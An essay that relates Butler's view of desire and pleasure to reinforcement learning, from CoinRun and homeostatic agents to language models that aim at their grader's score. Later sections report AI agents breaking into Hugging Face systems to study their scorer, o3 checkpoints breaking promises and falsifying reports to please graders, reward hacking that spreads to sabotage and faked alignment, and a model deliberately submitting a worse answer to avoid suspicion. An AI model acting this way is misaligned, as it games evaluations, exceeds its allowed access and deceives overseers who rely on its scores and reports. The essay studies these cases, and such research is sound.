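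Turner's main argument is that reward can strengthen a tendency to seek reward only if something like that tendency was already helping to guide the agent. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens whatever led the robot from the rubbish to the bin. Someone might ask why the robot shouldn't start out with the thought that binning rubbish leads to reward. Turner replies that if the room happened to be blue, we could just as well ask why it doesn't start out with the thought that binning rubbish leads to blue walls.

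Turner disputes the common objection that training, by selecting agents that get a lot of reward, must select agents that aim at reward. He compares training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their aim. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always comes with it. If the goal in every level is the only red object, training favours an agent that seeks red objects just as much as one that seeks reward. The behaviour of the agents that ran to the end of the level fits this argument well.

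Some theorems also show that certain learning methods are guaranteed to arrive at the policy that earns the most reward. Turner thinks these theorems have little bearing on real agents, because they apply only if the agent explores everything. He says that if such a theorem applied to people, their learning would force them to become drug addicts, since drugs would be so rewarding.

Turner also thinks a capable agent would have a reason to leave the button alone. A robot that cares about tidiness could foresee that rewarding itself for pressing the button would make it press buttons and stop tidying. It would refuse to press the button for the same reason Lincoln might refuse a pill that made him believe the pigs were safe.

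This resembles Butler's view, but Turner gives more weight to pleasure in people than Butler did. In a footnote, he guesses that most people who were not very hungry would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He also doubts that pleasure in the brain is the same as prediction error, though he says he does not know how they are related.

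### The reply of Cohen and colleagues

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion by considering a different kind of agent. Their idealised agent treats its observations, including its reward, as evidence about what its goal is, and then plans how to achieve that goal.

Such an agent playing CoinRun might suppose that its goal is to collect coins, or that its goal is to receive the number 10 by any means. Every coin it has collected is consistent with both, and Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the second. If the agent tried producing the number without a coin, it would still receive the number. It therefore has an incentive to take control of the source of its reward, which researchers call wireheading. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently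 advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the reasoning is that the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

Both arguments start from the ambiguity that misled the CoinRun agent. Several things went together in training, and it was unclear from the reward which of them mattered. Turner infers that training has no special tendency to make the reward itself the agent's goal. Cohen and colleagues infer that an agent which reasons about its goal can never rule out that the goal is the reward. These claims are compatible. The disagreement is about whether advanced agents will be bundles of strengthened tendencies or planners that treat reward as evidence about what they are supposed to achieve. Cohen and colleagues' argument depends heavily on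 the second assumption, because an agent that already cared about coins would not need to consult its reward to find out what to care about.

Cohen has replied to critics that it does not matter what the agent ultimately wants. If it uses its reward to work out what counts as success, and then pursues that, it will deliberately optimise reward even if it has some further reason for doing so. In terms of the hedonism dispute, a derived desire for reward would be enough. That is right as long as reward continues to serve the agent's further end. But an agent that wanted reward only because it had been a sign of coins would have no reason to give up coins for reward.

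### Revisions since 2022

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent learns what to do without a model of how the world will respond. This excludes planning, which is most of what makes Cohen and colleagues' agent dangerous.

He revised his view further in December 2025. He had argued that an agent would form other goals before it learned what reward was, so reward could only become a late and minor goal. He withdrew this argument because language models have already been trained on text about reward when their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that this training can strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously. He would be proved wrong by a system, trained in the standard way,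 that tampers with its reward signal and prefers reward to doing the task more than 70 per cent of the time in a wide range of settings.

*Two notions of a goal*, a reply to Turner from the same month, distinguishes the states an agent aims at from the measure used to judge its success in training. These are easy to tell apart in the CoinRun test because training had stopped and the agent was only acting. People, however, keep learning while they act. A woman eating bread may be pursuing the bread while her enjoyment strengthens her taste for it, which may be one reason why the pleasure that reinforces a desire is so easily mistaken for its aim.

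*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking as training becomes more varied. An agent can score well without representing reward. At the extreme, it could memorise a good action for every situation. But a habit such as running right is useful in only one game, whereas working out what earns reward and doing it might be useful in all of them. The post's mathematical model divides an agent's attempts at each task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. In this model, reward-seeking takes over once there are enough different tasks, even if it was rare to begin with, provided that reward-seeking attempts do better on average at first and that what the agent learns from them carries over to other tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do.

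Those are large assumptions, and the post describes several features of the model as unrealistic. One is the assumption that getting better at a task by ordinary means does nothing to help attempts that involve thinking about reward. A commenter also noted that arithmetic carries over well between tasks without being a way of seeking reward, so varied training might favour general skills instead. Turner had already allowed in 2022 that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward through many different tasks, but he pointed out that it would select just as strongly for agents that simply do what the trainer rewards.

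Moving the coin around in training corrects the CoinRun agent's mistake by separating the coin from the end of the level, so the agent learns to go for the coin. But if *Physics of RL* is right, this fix has a drawback. The agent is rewarded for collecting the coin wherever it is, so moving the coin never separates it from the reward. An agent that wanted the coin and an agent that wanted the reward would both collect the coin in every level. To tell them apart, the trainer would have to offer the reward without the coin, and the agent would have to be able to understand the offer.

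## Agents rewarded for meeting a goal or need they already have

The CoinRun agent got a reward of 10 for touching the coin, whatever it had been trying to do. Other reinforcement learning designs come closer to Butler's idea about bread and hunger, because they calculate the reward for an outcome partly from the agent's own state. The test for such a design is whether the reward for the same outcome changes when the agent's need or goal changes.

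### Food for an agent that is short of energy

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a theory of what makes food, water and warmth rewarding to an animal. Each thing that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, has a set point, which is its ideal level. The further the present level is from the set point, the stronger the animal's drive, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. In the simplest version, the drive is just the distance:

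reward = distance from the set point before − distance from the set point after

Suppose an agent's set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 20:

| Energy before | What the agent swallows | Energy after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Food | 80 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| 90 | Food | 110 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| 100 | Food | 120 | 0 − 20 = −20 |
| 60 | A stone | 60 | 40 − 40 = 0 |

The hungry agent gets 20 from food and nothing from the stone, as Butler would expect. He also thought that without an appetite for food, we would enjoy it no more than a stone. An agent with no set point for energy matches that case. Food would change nothing that affects its reward, so food and stone would both be worth 0. The agent at 100 does have a set point, and the meal takes it past that point, so food is worse for it than a stone. Cabanac's volunteers similarly disliked a sweet drink after a large dose of glucose.

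If the drive is just the distance, the meal is worth 20 to an agent at 60 and to an agent at 40, although food ought to be more rewarding to the agent at 40, which is hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin allow for this by raising the distances to a power. If the drive is the square of the distance, the meal is worth 40² − 20² = 1,200 at 60 and 60² − 40² = 2,000 at 40. In their theory, food can also be less rewarding to a very thirsty animal, so the reward may depend on needs that the food doesn't meet.

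The theory suggests an answer to Mackie's question of why pleasure should depend on a prior passion if pain does not. In the model, both depend on the set point, since moving towards it is rewarding and moving away from it is punishing. But this is doubtful as an account of pain in general, because a burnt fingertip hurts a great deal while hardly changing the body's temperature or glucose.

#### Taste as a sign that the need will be met

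An animal enjoys food long before it has digested any. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that taste gives an immediate estimate of how much of the need the food will meet, and that the reward depends on this estimate. They use the idea to explain an older experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Animals that got the water by mouth began to use the key, but animals that got the same amount through a tube into the stomach showed no interest in it.

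The water in the tube met the animal's need, but the animal had no sign of this, just as the man had no sign that his sister's ship had docked until he got the letter. Saccharin is like a letter with false good news, because it tastes as if it will supply energy but supplies none. So in this theory reward follows the *apparent* meeting of a need, much as Heathwood holds that satisfaction requires only that a person believes he is getting what he wants.

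Keramati and Gutkin tie reward to need, but they have to add a term for very palatable food to explain why animals keep eating when they have had enough. Suppose the term is worth 25. The agent at 100 then gets −20 + 25 = 5 from its meal and has a reason to keep eating. This part of the reward doesn't depend on the agent lacking anything, so it resembles the pleasure that Broad's bon vivant took in the savoury at the end of his dinner.

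#### Whether the agent wants the food

A set point gives the agent a need, and a need is not yet a desire. In one of their simulations, Keramati and Gutkin start the agent with no preferences about what to do. It moves at random and gradually comes to repeat whatever has brought it closer to its set point. If the same agent learned to find food, the order of events would be:

need for food → food → reward → tendency to seek food

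Butler thought the desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating. This agent finds its first meal rewarding although it was not looking for food, and it develops a tendency to seek food only afterwards. Butler's premise is true of this agent only if being short of energy counts as wanting food.

Once the agent has learned to seek food, we may not be able to tell from its behaviour whether it is pursuing the food, the right energy level or the reward. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the agent closest to its set point over time. An agent that cared only about reward would therefore do the same things as one that cared only about its energy level, if both acted optimally.

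If later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, an agent that cared only about total reward would have different preferences from one that cared about its energy level. Suppose an agent with an energy level of 60 can eat until it reaches 100, for a total reward of 40. It could instead let its energy fall to 20, for a reward of −40, and then eat until it reaches 100, for a reward of 80. The total is again 40, so the first agent would be indifferent between the two routes, while the second would object to nearly starving on the way. Discounting later rewards can make the two agents act alike. If the second reward counts for only nine tenths of its value, the detour is worth −40 + 72 = 32, and both agents will avoid it.

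Keramati and Gutkin also describe an agent that plans. It predicts the taste an action will produce, works out from its present state how much that would reduce its drive, and chooses accordingly. Such an agent could explain the behavior of the salt-starved rats. If it had learned that a lever comes before a salty taste, it could calculate as soon as its sodium fell that salt would now reduce its drive. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to sodium appetite.

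In this theory, "reward" means the reduction in the need. When the planning agent calculates that salt will be rewarding, it is calculating that salt will reduce its sodium deficit. A hedonist may see support in the fact that an expectation of reward guides the agent's choices, but the agent has no separate expectation of pleasure that could explain why it wants salt.

Evolution presumably gave animals their set points, and a programmer chooses them for artificial agents such as those in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. Where a set point comes from doesn't settle whether such an agent could want food for its own sake. Hume thought nature gave us hunger and still held that hunger is a desire for food.

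### A goal written into the input

A goal resembles a desire more than a need does, because a goal is directed at something. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal as part of its input. In a simple version, it gets a reward of 1 if it reaches a state that matches its current goal, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a household robot's current goal is to be next to the red cup. When it reaches the cup, it gets a reward of 1. If its goal had been the blue bowl, it would have got 0 for reaching the cup. Reaching the cup is rewarding only because it was the goal, which is very close to what Butler thought about bread.

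At the start of training, though, the robot's "goal" is only a label in its input. The robot has not yet learned to act on the label and moves around at random. If it bumps into the red cup while the label is "red cup", it still gets a reward of 1. The label comes before the reward, but the reward produces the robot's inclination to act on the label.

Training might also produce an inclination the designer didn't intend. If the red cup always stood beside the sink, the robot might learn to go to the sink whenever the label was "red cup", just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the wall. Its reward would still depend on the goal in the label, but the robot would be pursuing something else. Butler's argument works only if the goal that makes the outcome rewarding is also the goal that moves the agent.

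Even if training goes as planned, there are two ways to describe the result. The robot may want to be next to the cup for its own sake while it has that label, as people want food for its own sake until they have eaten. Or it may always want to match its label, and being next to the cup is only a means of matching the current one. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour as long as someone else sets the label.

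A robot that wanted to match its label would behave differently from one that wanted to be next to the cup, if it could change the label and understood what that would do. The first robot could change the label to the spot where it was already standing, but the second would have no reason to do this and might avoid it, because it would then stop heading for the cup. Lincoln would face a similar choice with the imaginary pill, between saving the pigs and merely being satisfied about them.

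### Agents that set their own goals

Some agents generate both their own goals and their own learning signals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Cédric Colas and colleagues, calls these agents "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal". The household robot would not count as autotelic, because its goals come from outside.

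In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an autotelic agent draws a goal at the beginning of each training episode, acts on a policy that takes the goal into account, and scores itself with a reward function for that goal. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, discuss agents of this kind that explore worlds described in text. These worlds offer no reward, so all the reward comes from reaching goals the agent has set.

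Butler wrote that self-love would have nothing to pursue without the particular passions. This is literally true of an agent rewarded only for meeting goals it already has, since without goals it would get no reward. Making reward its only goal would not help, because a program would already need the reward's value in order to calculate it.

This is a version of Feinberg's regress that a programmer could run into. It arises because the agent has only one source of reward. If the designer added a coin that always gave a reward of 1, the agent could pursue reward by pursuing the coin, as Jones could pursue pleasure by eating toffee.

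An autotelic agent also needs a way to choose between goals. If it chose them only to collect as many 1s as possible, it could set itself the goal of being where it already was, succeed at once and learn nothing. Teodorescu and Yuan expect a successful agent to look for varied and interesting outcomes and ignore random or unachievable ones. It would begin with easy goals and use the skills it gained from them to reach harder ones.

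So the agent may adopt a goal for the sake of something else, such as learning, much as Sidgwick's player comes to care about winning because he wanted an exciting game. But for the rest of the episode, its reward depends on whether it reaches the goal, not on how much it learns. If the goal stopped being instructive halfway through, an agent that wanted it only as a means to learning would drop it. In the basic design, the agent has no such reason to drop it, because the reward for reaching it stays the same.

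### People whom experimenters tell what to want

People can take on a goal in a few seconds and then learn from whether they reach it. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) studied people learning by trial and error which responses were correct. The feedback was sometimes points and sometimes an unfamiliar abstract image that the researchers had told them to treat as their goal. People learned from the images too, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in circuits that use dopamine.

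Molinaro and Collins (2023) obtained the same result with a different task in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*. Their participants saw six pictures, of vegetables for example, and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each, so someone who guessed would be right a third of the time. In some blocks, a correct key brought up "+1" and a wrong key "+0". In the others, participants first saw two fractal patterns, one labeled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal". They then saw a picture and pressed a key, and if the key was correct, the goal pattern appeared without its label.

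| Goal pattern | Participants | Correct with points | Correct with patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| The same throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

When the pattern was new on every trial, participants had no history with it that could have made it pleasant. They learned from it because they had just adopted it as their goal. Afterwards, they rated how rewarding it had felt to obtain goal patterns at about 3.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly lower than for points. When the pattern stayed the same, participants also came to like it. They preferred it to the other pattern by 0.05 of a point before the instructions, a difference no greater than expected by chance, and by 0.65 at the end.

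A goal can make even a normally disappointing outcome useful as feedback. In *When 0 is good*, Pan, Molinaro and Collins (2025) told 90 participants on some trials that their goal was "+0". With two pictures to learn, participants were right 83 per cent of the time when the goal was "+0" and 90 per cent when it was "+1". With six pictures, the figures were 71 and 75 per cent.

Keeping an arbitrary goal in mind seems to take effort. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2026), Molinaro and Collins found that 54 participants learned less well as the number of goal patterns in a block rose from one to four. Another 51 learned better when a single feature, such as colour, distinguished all the goal patterns than when they had to consider three features together, although they saw each pattern equally often. Molinaro and Collins think people at first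 hold the goal in working memory and can later use a simple rule to recognise it with less effort. They regard outcomes like these goal patterns as a third class of reward, besides primary rewards such as food and secondary rewards such as money.

If that is right, it is the closest laboratory evidence yet for Butler's premise. But people can learn from a pattern without enjoying it. A participant could treat the goal pattern simply as a sign that she had pressed the right key. When Pan and colleagues compared mathematical models of their participants' choices, the best model combined working memory with a habit of repeating earlier responses, and included no reinforcement learning. Participants' ratings of how rewarding the patterns felt are better evidence of satisfaction, but they were made looking back on the whole task. The dopamine signals do not show whether participants enjoyed the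 patterns, since dopamine seems more closely connected with "wanting" than with "liking".

In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated goals from rewards by asking people to pick either the best or the worst of several options. People's choices and brain activity depended more on how well an option fitted the task than on how rewarding it was. But the researchers also found distinct signals of expected reward, which suggests that the brain tracks how good an option is even when the person is looking for the worst one.

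Participants probably wanted the fractals only as a means of doing the task properly or earning their course credit, and would have lost interest in them once the session ended. If the fractals did satisfy them, the satisfaction came from a derived desire. That doesn't show that wanting something strongly enough is always sufficient for satisfaction, because they also learned from each fractal that they were doing well, just as the father learned from the lit pharmacy sign that medicine was near.

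### Language models that score their own answers

Trainers usually get the reward for a language model from people's judgements or from a separate scoring program. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model supply it instead. Their method goes in rounds:

1. The model writes several answers to a request.
2. A prompt instructs the same model to act as a judge and score the answers.
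3. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those it scored highly, and less likely to write answers like those it scored poorly.
4. The updated model starts the next round.

Yuan and colleagues reported that the model became better at following instructions and at judging answers. Better judgements could then improve the next round of training, though the researchers expected the improvement to level off in practice.

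The model's reward is the score it gives its own answer, and that score depends on standards the model already has. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and the model writes a short, confident answer and a longer one that recommends asking a pharmacist. A model whose standards favor caution might give the short answer a 2 and the longer one a 4, while a model whose standards favor brevity might give the same two answers the opposite scores.

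However, a standard is not necessarily a desire. A dog show judge can apply the rules for each breed without wanting any particular dog to win. The researchers also supply part of the standard through their instructions to the judging model. Before training, the model may rate cautious answers highly without being inclined to write them. Training brings its writing into line with its judgements, so here too the reward comes before the inclination.

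Researchers have since varied the method. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) aims to make a model's different internal ways of scoring agree, and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses past and future versions of the model to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) mathematically analyses a simpler version with no judge, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the model's probability of giving it. Answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 get rewards of about −0.51 and −1.61, so training favours the first. The paper cites work from 2025 in which this kind of reward did better on reasoning tasks than complex reward models trained for the purpose.

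This reward depends entirely on the model's prior state, but that state is an inclination to say something, not a wish for it to be true or useful. If a man were paid for doing whatever he was already most likely to do, his pay would depend on his habits, including those he would rather not have, and it could rise without any improvement in what he did. Similarly, if training raises the probability of the first answer from 0.6 to 0.8, its reward rises from −0.51 to about −0.22 although its wording is the same, and the increase would be just as large if the answer were wrong.

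A model that judges its own answers could have a similar problem. Its scores might rise because its answers had improved or because it had become more lenient, just as a student who marks her own essays can get better marks by lowering her standards. The woman with the bread can't satisfy her hunger this way, because deciding to count a pebble as food wouldn't make it filling.

### Goals that define a reward and goals that help to earn it

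An agent's goals can also affect its reward by changing what it does, without changing what earns the reward. This is easy to confuse with the effect that interested Butler. A student who badly wants to be a doctor revises hard and gets higher marks in her exams than she would have without that ambition. Her marks therefore depend on what she wants, but an examiner would give the same paper the same mark whoever had written it and for whatever reason.

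Suppose a tutor marks a student's essays by how far they meet goals the student has set for herself. The same essay might get a high mark if she was aiming for clarity and a low one if she was aiming for originality, so her goals help to define the reward.

Hunger normally sends the woman to the kitchen and makes the bread satisfying when she gets there. Butler's premise concerns only the second effect, which would remain if someone handed her the bread. The household robot is similar, because if someone carries it to the red cup, it still gets a reward of 1 or 0 depending on its goal.

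*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how an AI system might perform well in training as a means to some other goal. Such a system would have its goal before it got the reward, and might not have got the reward without that goal. But the goal would be like the student's ambition, because the scoring rule would give the same reward to any system that behaved the same way. So this would not be an example of Butler's premise. It would not be an example of hedonism either, because the system would want the reward only for the sake of its goal.

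## Language models that aim at the score

The maze agent probably had no notion of reward to aim at. Current language models' training data includes a great deal of text about how developers train and test AI systems, and some of these models act on beliefs about how a grader will judge their work. Such a model might want to get the task done, to get a high score, or to get reward in training. The same behavior usually achieves all three, so it takes some effort to find out which one the model wants.

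### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes what the agents seem to have been trying to achieve. METR found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

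Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Many of the agents that began cheating had a task that was unintentionally impossible. They soon worked out the required data another way, but did not submit it because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had not obtained as intended. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and METR thinks the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the data they had. Their belief about the scorer kept them going although it was false, much as the prospect of a warm shower can move someone to step into one that will scald them.

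METR used AI systems to label the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 per cent of the agents, and the solutions or records were the main reason for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check the labels closely, and thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

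The agents' desire to understand the scorer was presumably derived from a desire to get a pass. An agent that wanted only to do the task would have had no use for a faked success once it knew the task was impossible. Their behavior is therefore fairly good evidence that many of the agents were aiming at the scorer's verdict rather than the work it was supposed to certify.

It is less clear that each agent cared only about its own verdict. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn how to pass. Many of these thought they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But agents also shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and 21 of the 100 gave helping their peers as a reason for joining the attack. Butler would have treated a desire for another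 agent to pass in the same way as a desire for a friend to win a prize. The agents may, however, have cooperated out of a habit learned in training.

### What a model's written reasoning can show

These findings depend heavily on the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working on a problem. METR noticed that the agents were keen to alter the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. That may have made the reasoning more candid, but a candid account of a motive can still be mistaken. Lincoln was presumably candid in the coach, and philosophers still dispute whether he was right about his motive.

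A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing the belief down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies of the model saved at different points in training. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

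Evidence from the internal activity of newer models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

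An experimenter might tell the model in its prompt what the grader prefers and observe what it does. OpenAI, in its own account of the research, considers this measure unreliable because models can distrust what they read in a prompt. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model's choice to side with the users looked like loyalty to them, but the model said it should do so because graders would reward it.

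### Changing the grader while the task stays the same

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before giving it the task. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, from which it would learn that the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same task. The measure, in its simplest form, is:

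gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it and the leadership opposes it − rate when the grader opposes it and the leadership favours it

The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader likes and what everyone else likes. If a model learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it might reasonably infer that everyone else likes that style too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers saw this happen in their early experiments.

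In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. The checkpoints came from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They broke the promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
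| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its word when it believed the grader wanted the job finished. It mostly kept its word when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though, according to the documents, the leadership would have preferred a finished job. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed a similar contrast between the checkpoints.

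The researchers also tested matters of pure style, such as whether a program puts text in single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users, the leadership or European law grew during training. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. So the later checkpoints were not simply more obedient to any authority they had read about.

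To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please. But on three of the four tests, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers think this version had learned its role poorly, and the original model already favoured the grader. The method could also be biased towards the grader, though a constant bias would not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints.

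All the evidence of growth comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and o3 is old by late-2026 standards. The method also works better for finding reward-seeking than for ruling it out. If the two copies behave alike, the model may not be seeking reward, or it may not have recalled the documents during the task.

### What else a model learns when cheating pays

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the trainer did not intend, for example by altering a test instead of writing a program that passes it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examines what else a model learns when training rewards this. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model some knowledge of such tricks, through invented documents or prompts, and then trained it on coding environments the company had used in production.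 The model learned to cheat, and it also began to fake agreement with its trainers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, including of the code for the study itself.

If the model had learned to want only a high score, it is hard to see why it would sabotage a research project. Training that rewarded only the score seems to have given it other dispositions. One of the remedies that worked was "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that the trick is acceptable. The model can then earn the same reward by the same trick, with less effect on the rest of its behaviour.

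Others have had trouble reproducing the wider effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, used openly available models, which learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned in other ways only sometimes. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, left out the preparatory documents. They trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, by reinforcement learning alone on a varied set of coding tasks that could be cheated. Both models came to cheat often, but their results on six tests of wider misalignment, taken from the Anthropic study, essentially did not change. Telling the models in mid-training that cheating was evil reduced the cheating only for a while and did not make them more misaligned.

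Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that their models had acquired a general drive for reward. Such a drive should have led the models to cheat fairly evenly wherever a score could be gamed. Instead, they cheated readily in situations like those they had trained on and often gave up early elsewhere. In one maze task, a model could look around to discover how its reward was calculated, then exploit this. It usually didn't look, but it exploited the calculation the few times it did. Their best guess is that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them.

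Højmark and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had made from the same two original models. They tested which of two equivalent ways of writing a list in code the models chose, a choice unrelated to cheating. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. They took these results as a sign of a broad tendency to satisfy the grader.

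The two results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Højmark and colleagues gave their models a belief about what the grader rewarded, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov's models had to find out. A man might always take the better-paid job when he knows the wages, yet never ask about them. He is sensitive to money, but we would hesitate to say he lives for it.

### A score is an external thing

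Suppose some model wants a high score for its own sake. A number in a log is external in Butler's sense, like food or fame, and so is a grader's approval. The model's desire for a high score would therefore be what Butler calls a particular passion.

A language model that aims at the score resembles a miser more than a hedonist. The miser wants money for its own sake, although money is useful for what it buys. Similarly, the model aims at the score for its own sake, although developers use scores to find out whether a model has done what they wanted. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a related mistake by developers. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means, and in a simple example even a slight confusion of the two leads to severe misalignment.

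Butler's argument therefore doesn't rule out reward-seeking agents. He held that some pleasures depend on a prior desire for something else, and a model that wants a high score is no exception to that. It also avoids the regress that faced Feinberg's Jones. A model that wanted nothing except a high score would have something definite to pursue, because the scorer settles what counts as one. (A model that scores its own answers is less secure in this respect.)

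The argument also doesn't show that these agents seek pleasure. To seek pleasure, a model would have to want the score only as a means to some inner state of its own. We could then expect it to accept that state without the score, just as Lincoln would have accepted the pill if he had wanted only peace of mind. None of the experiments above offered a model that choice.

The timing of scores makes the hedonistic account less natural. An agent's run usually ends when it submits its work, before it can learn its score. One of the July agents noted that the evidence from its experiment would arrive only after it had exited, and went ahead for the sake of its peers. These agents resemble Sidgwick's men who gave up their lives for fame they did not expect to enjoy. The hedonist can reply, as he did about those men, that the agent enjoys the prospect while it works. The agents' reasoning does contain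 exclamations of delight, but a model trained on human writing could produce those without feeling anything. Whether language models feel pleasure is unsettled, but even if they do, a score is different from pleasure in a score.

### Whether training on a score makes every other aim a derived one

One could agree that a score is an external thing and still hold that it is the *only* thing such a model wants for its own sake. Training responds to nothing but the score. So if the model seems to care about working code or honest answers, it must have learned to want them because they bring high scores:

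desire for a high score, plus the belief that good work will bring it → derived desire to do good work → good work → high score

This is Sober's objection about Lincoln, with the score in place of peace of mind. It is a sound reply to a developer who argues that a model must care about honesty because it behaved honestly throughout training. As long as the grader rewards honesty, a model that cares about the score will behave the same way as one that cares about honesty.

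But Sober's objection shows only that a desire *could* be derived. The claim that training on a score must make every other aim derived is much stronger, and Turner had already disputed it in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The sabotage in Anthropic's study is also evidence against this claim, and the agents that risked their own scores are less clear evidence against it.

The o3 results give it some support. In the late checkpoint, promise-keeping depended mostly on what the model thought the grader wanted, which is how a derived desire behaves. But the model might also have had some regard for promises in themselves and a stronger desire for the grader's approval, just as some of Batson's students may have wanted to help Elaine but wanted even more to avoid painful shocks. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to remove the grader altogether and see whether the model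 still kept its promises.

The objection can also apply to the score itself. A model might want high scores only so that its developers will not modify it, or so that they will give it influence later. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking, as opposed to terminal reward-seeking, in which the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake. They mention a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model got the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up part of its score to avoid being caught, perhaps to keep the rest or perhaps for some further purpose.

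### Tests that could tell the aims apart

The three simplest aims predict different behaviour if the experimenter can change what the model believes:

| What the model believes | It wants the task done | It wants a high score | It wants reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader has a new standard, and the task is the same | Works as before | Follows the new standard | Follows the new standard |
| The score goes into a log, and training ignores it | Works as before | Still tries to raise the score | Has no reason to raise the score |
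| Nobody will score the work | Works as before | Has no reason to do it well | Has no reason to do it well |

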